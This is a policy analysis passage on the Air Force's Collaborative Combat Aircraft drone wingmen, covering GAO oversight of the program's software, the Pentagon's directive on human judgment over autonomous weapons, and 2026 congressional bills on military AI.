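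In December 2022, GAO raised the wider question of how the Pentagon's aircraft fit together when it asked for a joint review of crewed tactical aircraft. A review limited to crewed aircraft would now leave out CCAs, as do the totals in the Air Force's fighter report to Congress.

### Software and autonomy

GAO scores programs on seven development practices, such as collecting user feedback and testing a complete prototype, but none measures how well autonomous software performs. Even if CCA had an entry in the annual assessment, its scorecard would not show whether the aircraft could find the right target or respond sensibly when it lost contact with the pilot. GAO would have to cover that in a separate study or in the text of the entry.

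GAO's findings on software are mostly about management. In March 2025 the defense secretary told programs to prefer a purchasing route designed for software, which allows frequent releases and regular contact with users. Only three programs in the 2026 assessment reported using it. Another 48 used modern software methods on other routes. GAO has found that the Pentagon's requirements process for those routes generally does not suit software released in small, frequent updates. It recommended changes, which the Pentagon had not made by July 2026. Buying CCA's mission autonomy separately might make the software route easier to use, but there is no confirmation that the Air Force has used it.

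Only four of 19 middle-tier programs had completed the recommended cybersecurity assessments, or planned to, before moving to another acquisition pathway. Some others planned to test later, when GAO says vulnerabilities are harder to fix. GAO's general warning about weapons that depend on software suggests that late testing would be a particular concern for CCA, because an attacker who disrupted the aircraft's software or its link to the fighter could make it useless, or dangerous to the pilot it was supporting. GAO has not publicly reported such a flaw in CCA.

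GAO has also studied modular open systems standards. In January 2025 it made 14 recommendations on how the Pentagon plans and pays for modular systems. The Pentagon agreed, but a year later had carried out only three. Two of the programs GAO reviewed in 2026 reported that their biggest difficulty was standards changing after they had begun verifying their designs. CCA could face the same problem, since the Air Force is now producing two different airframes that are supposed to accept separately purchased software. GAO's findings suggest that House authorizers were right to ask about these standards early.

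The CCA program may be doing better than most at involving users. Of the 48 programs GAO examined, 45 collected user feedback or planned to, but only 13 had or planned formal agreements to keep users involved during development. The Air Force has its Experimental Operations Unit for this. Senate authorizers asked about overlap with other testing, but any overlap may be worth paying for if it lets pilots influence the software before the Air Force has bought most of the aircraft.

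### Outside research

The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute outside government, also assessed CCA in *Ready Player None* (2025). Its author, a Navy reservist, had worked on the staff of the National Defense Strategy Commission, a bipartisan group that Congress set up to review defense strategy.

GAO mostly measures programs against their own cost and schedule baselines and against good commercial practice. A program could do well on all of these measures and still produce an aircraft poorly suited to a war with China. Outside researchers are freer than auditors to ask whether the Air Force should buy a different aircraft or none at all.

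GAO has more access to Pentagon information than outside researchers do. For its 2026 assessment, it sent questionnaires to 72 programs, took cost data from an internal Pentagon system, and checked officials' answers against documents such as risk assessments and independent cost estimates. The Pentagon then had a chance to correct mistakes in a draft. A research institute cannot require the Air Force to share its cost records, so the Air Force could dispute an institute's estimate of what a CCA costs without revealing the real figure.

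## What have legislators said about human judgment in the use of these aircraft?

Most of legislators' known remarks about human judgment concern autonomous weapons in general. Few address CCA, and the clearest is a House committee's request for a briefing on how pilots would control the aircraft. It is unconfirmed whether members questioned Air Force leaders about CCA weapons release in Armed Services or Appropriations hearings between 2023 and 2026, so the small number of known remarks is not evidence that members ignored the subject.

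### What the software would do, and who is writing it

Neither the Congressional Research Service's account of CCA nor the Air Force's announcement of the June 2026 contracts lists the tasks the software would perform or the decisions a pilot would still make. Neither states whether a pilot must approve each shot.

The Air Force calls the aircraft semi-autonomous. Pentagon weapons policy defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. Its software may still find and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, choose when to fire and guide the weapon. Under that definition, a pilot could select a formation of four enemy fighters and let the CCA decide when to fire, but an order to attack any fighter of a certain model would make the CCA an autonomous weapon. The Air Force may be using the word more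 loosely, to mean that the aircraft partly flies itself.

The June contracts created a pool of six companies that can supply mission autonomy software over six years. Anduril, Shield AI and RTX's Collins Aerospace also won money for the first of two six-month competitive phases. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center expects the service to choose a primary provider for Increment 1 by summer 2027, though it could still license software from any of the six. The Air Force will pay the full license fee only if the software meets its users' needs.

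All the companies must follow government-owned open standards. By early 2026 the Air Force had put Collins software on General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Shield AI's on Anduril's YFQ-44A, according to Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy*. Only the Collins pairing had flown by then.

The Air Force thus ordered the airframes about a year before it expects to choose their main software. If members of Congress ask today how a CCA would sort targets, the answer may depend on which company's software the Air Force chooses. Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* reports that a YFQ-42A crashed during flight testing in April 2026 after an autopilot program error, which stopped YFQ-42A flights for a little more than a month. An autopilot error is weak evidence about how well the mission software would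 handle a target.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper, the US government called the word flexible and explained that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

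The Pentagon directive's standard of human judgment is much looser than requiring a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who sets the mission, area, time limit and permitted targets might meet the standard even if nobody approves each shot. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense when the current version came out.

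It does impose other conditions. The services must test weapons in realistic settings against an adaptive enemy. A weapon must keep its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get further instructions. Operators need training, a display they can readily understand, and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. When the software changes after operational testing, the Pentagon must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. This last condition matters for CCA because the Air Force intends to update the software often and may replace one company's product with another's.

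Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, generally need an additional review. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Weapons that are semi-autonomous in all their modes are exempt, as are some human-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks. A CCA that shot down missiles aimed at its fighter might qualify for the second exemption, in which case its software could select those targets without the senior review. A mode in which the CCA selected and attacked enemy aircraft on its own would need the review.

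It is unconfirmed whether CCA has had a review under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. If CCA needs a review, the first approval should have come already, since the June contracts cover engineering and manufacturing development as well as production.

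The 2023 version of the directive was still current in March 2026. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and review it every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security, an online law and policy journal, published an article on how the Pentagon should revise its definitions. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has since issued a new version.

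### What members have asked, and what the law requires the Pentagon to report

Of the known committee texts, the House Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2026 request for a briefing on the interfaces between pilots and CCAs comes closest to addressing human judgment over these aircraft. The request, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, does not mention weapons release. But the directive depends on these interfaces, because a pilot cannot exercise much judgment through a display that is hard to follow in combat. With two CCAs per fighter, the pilot would have to supervise both while flying the fighter in combat.

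The Congressional Research Service has also suggested that members of Congress weigh the risks and benefits of relying more on autonomy. It notes that future CCAs may respond to changes in a battle faster and more effectively than human operators. The suggestion comes from congressional staff and does not show what any legislator thinks.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, has asked more pointed questions, though about autonomous weapons generally. In a June 12, 2026, letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how a hurried update of the directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether adversaries might manipulate poorly tested weapons into causing it. He also asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. He requested answers by June 26, and it is unconfirmed whether Hegseth replied. The letter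 does not mention CCA, but friendly fire is an obvious risk for armed drones that fly beside American pilots.

At a hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The warning was about military AI in general.

Congress has imposed three relevant reporting duties, all through annual authorization acts. The Congressional Research Service describes them, but the table's last column is an inference from the directive's definitions.

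| Authorization act | What the Pentagon must do | Bearing on CCA |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | Notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, with reasons | Shows when the rules for CCA change |
| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | Report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Probably none while CCA is semi-autonomous |
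| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Notify Congress of any waiver issued under the directive | None unless CCA needs a senior review and the Pentagon waives it |

The Pentagon could therefore comply with all three without telling Congress anything about CCA, as long as it didn't change the directive and classed the aircraft as semi-autonomous. Only section 251 is likely to matter soon. If the Pentagon met the September deadline, the committees should have received an explanation by early October, whether or not it was made public.

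### The 2026 bills

Senators introduced at least six bills on military AI in 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) finds that nearly all of them would require some form of human control, but none fully defines it. The bills cover military AI broadly, and their effect on CCA would depend on how the Pentagon classed the aircraft.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March. It would prohibit three military uses of AI, including the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026). It would also limit autonomous weapons and require proof that AI systems used to apply force make no more errors than trained human operators. Responsible Statecraft reported that the defense secretary could waive the limits on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances".

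Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed barring most fully autonomous weapons. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, she called for rules that "keep humans in charge". Her bill would also require a person to review uncertain or anomalous AI outputs. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wanted people in the chain of command to "exercise responsibility for the use of any lethal technology", in a statement quoted by McMillan. His bill would require that operators be able to activate and disable a system, and that systems be tested regardless of a program's purchasing route.

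Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, tried to spell out human responsibility in a bill that would require operators to understand the situation in which they use a weapon, with help from both training and the weapon's design. Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, also proposed a study of how AI affects the skills and performance of its users. For CCA, such a study could cover how much a fighter pilot can supervise at once.

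Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the bill that has gone furthest. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Coons is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the defense spending bill. In the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed (2026) argue that the Pentagon must move quickly to compete with China and Russia, but with equal care. Coons wanted safeguards against "deadly accidents or misfires" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026).

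In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons-Reed bill into its fiscal 2027 authorization bill, along with substantial parts of Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted the language into the base text, the draft from which the committee starts work. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) sets out what it would require:

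- Personnel would exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's phrase, and commanders and operators would keep "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.
- People would be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and fail-safe mechanisms would allow manual control.
- The weapon would keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.
- The Pentagon would keep a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

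The text would also write the directive's review process into law and prohibit the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

The committee approved the whole bill 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it, citing its cost and the war with Iran, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

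In the House, the Armed Services Committee's version of the defense bill would extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 (Stassis, 2026, *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote*), but it is unconfirmed whether that language was still in it. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. None of the 2026 proposals had become law by the start of December.

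### Should the law set the rule?

Supporters of a law point out that the Pentagon can change its own policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told the armed services committees that the directive's key phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Trump's June memorandum makes this a practical concern. A single official, the deputy secretary of defense, can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Existing law requires the Pentagon to inform Congress of changes and waivers but gives Congress no power to stop them.

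The argument is especially strong for CCA because the Air Force is buying the software separately from the aircraft. Congress could fund an aircraft on the understanding that a pilot selects its targets, and the Air Force could later load software that selects them itself. Under the directive, senior Pentagon officials would have to approve that change, but Congress would not.

The Senate's language would only partly solve this problem. It would stop the Pentagon from dropping the standard, but it keeps the word "appropriate". A critic of Slotkin's bill told Responsible Statecraft that the word was a loophole when left undefined. Small Wars Journal reported that the provision would prevent people from being removed from the decisions that lead to a strike. That probably overstates the provision's effect, since the directive it draws on already permits weapons that select their own targets.

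The main argument against a fixed rule is that an enemy can jam communications. A CCA facing dense air defenses may lose contact with its pilot. If the law required a person to approve each shot, an enemy could cheaply disarm an expensive fleet by jamming the link, and the crewed fighters would lose their support when they needed it most. The Congressional Research Service notes that some believe autonomous weapons could operate where jamming defeats traditional ones. It also cites the US government's argument that automated targeting can be more accurate and put fewer civilians at risk. Congress might also take a year or more to amend a bad rule, while the Pentagon can revise a directive in months.

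This is a good argument against requiring approval for each shot, but a weaker one against the Senate's language, which doesn't require it. Even a semi-autonomous CCA could finish an attack after losing contact if the pilot had already selected the target. The directive also creates some of the same problem, because a weapon that can't keep an attack within its commander's limits must break off or ask for instructions, and it can't ask if the link is jammed.

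An enemy aircraft that appears after the link has failed presents a harder case. A CCA that is not allowed to select a new target could lose the fight or leave the pilot it supports exposed. But an enemy who can jam the link may also be using decoys or feeding false signals to the sensors, and the directive lists all of these as causes of weapon failure. If the software could choose targets alone, it would be doing so when it was more likely to choose wrongly. The Senate's requirement that people be able to intervene would not resolve this, because nobody can intervene without a working link. The Pentagon would still have to decide what the aircraft may do on its own and program those limits before takeoff.
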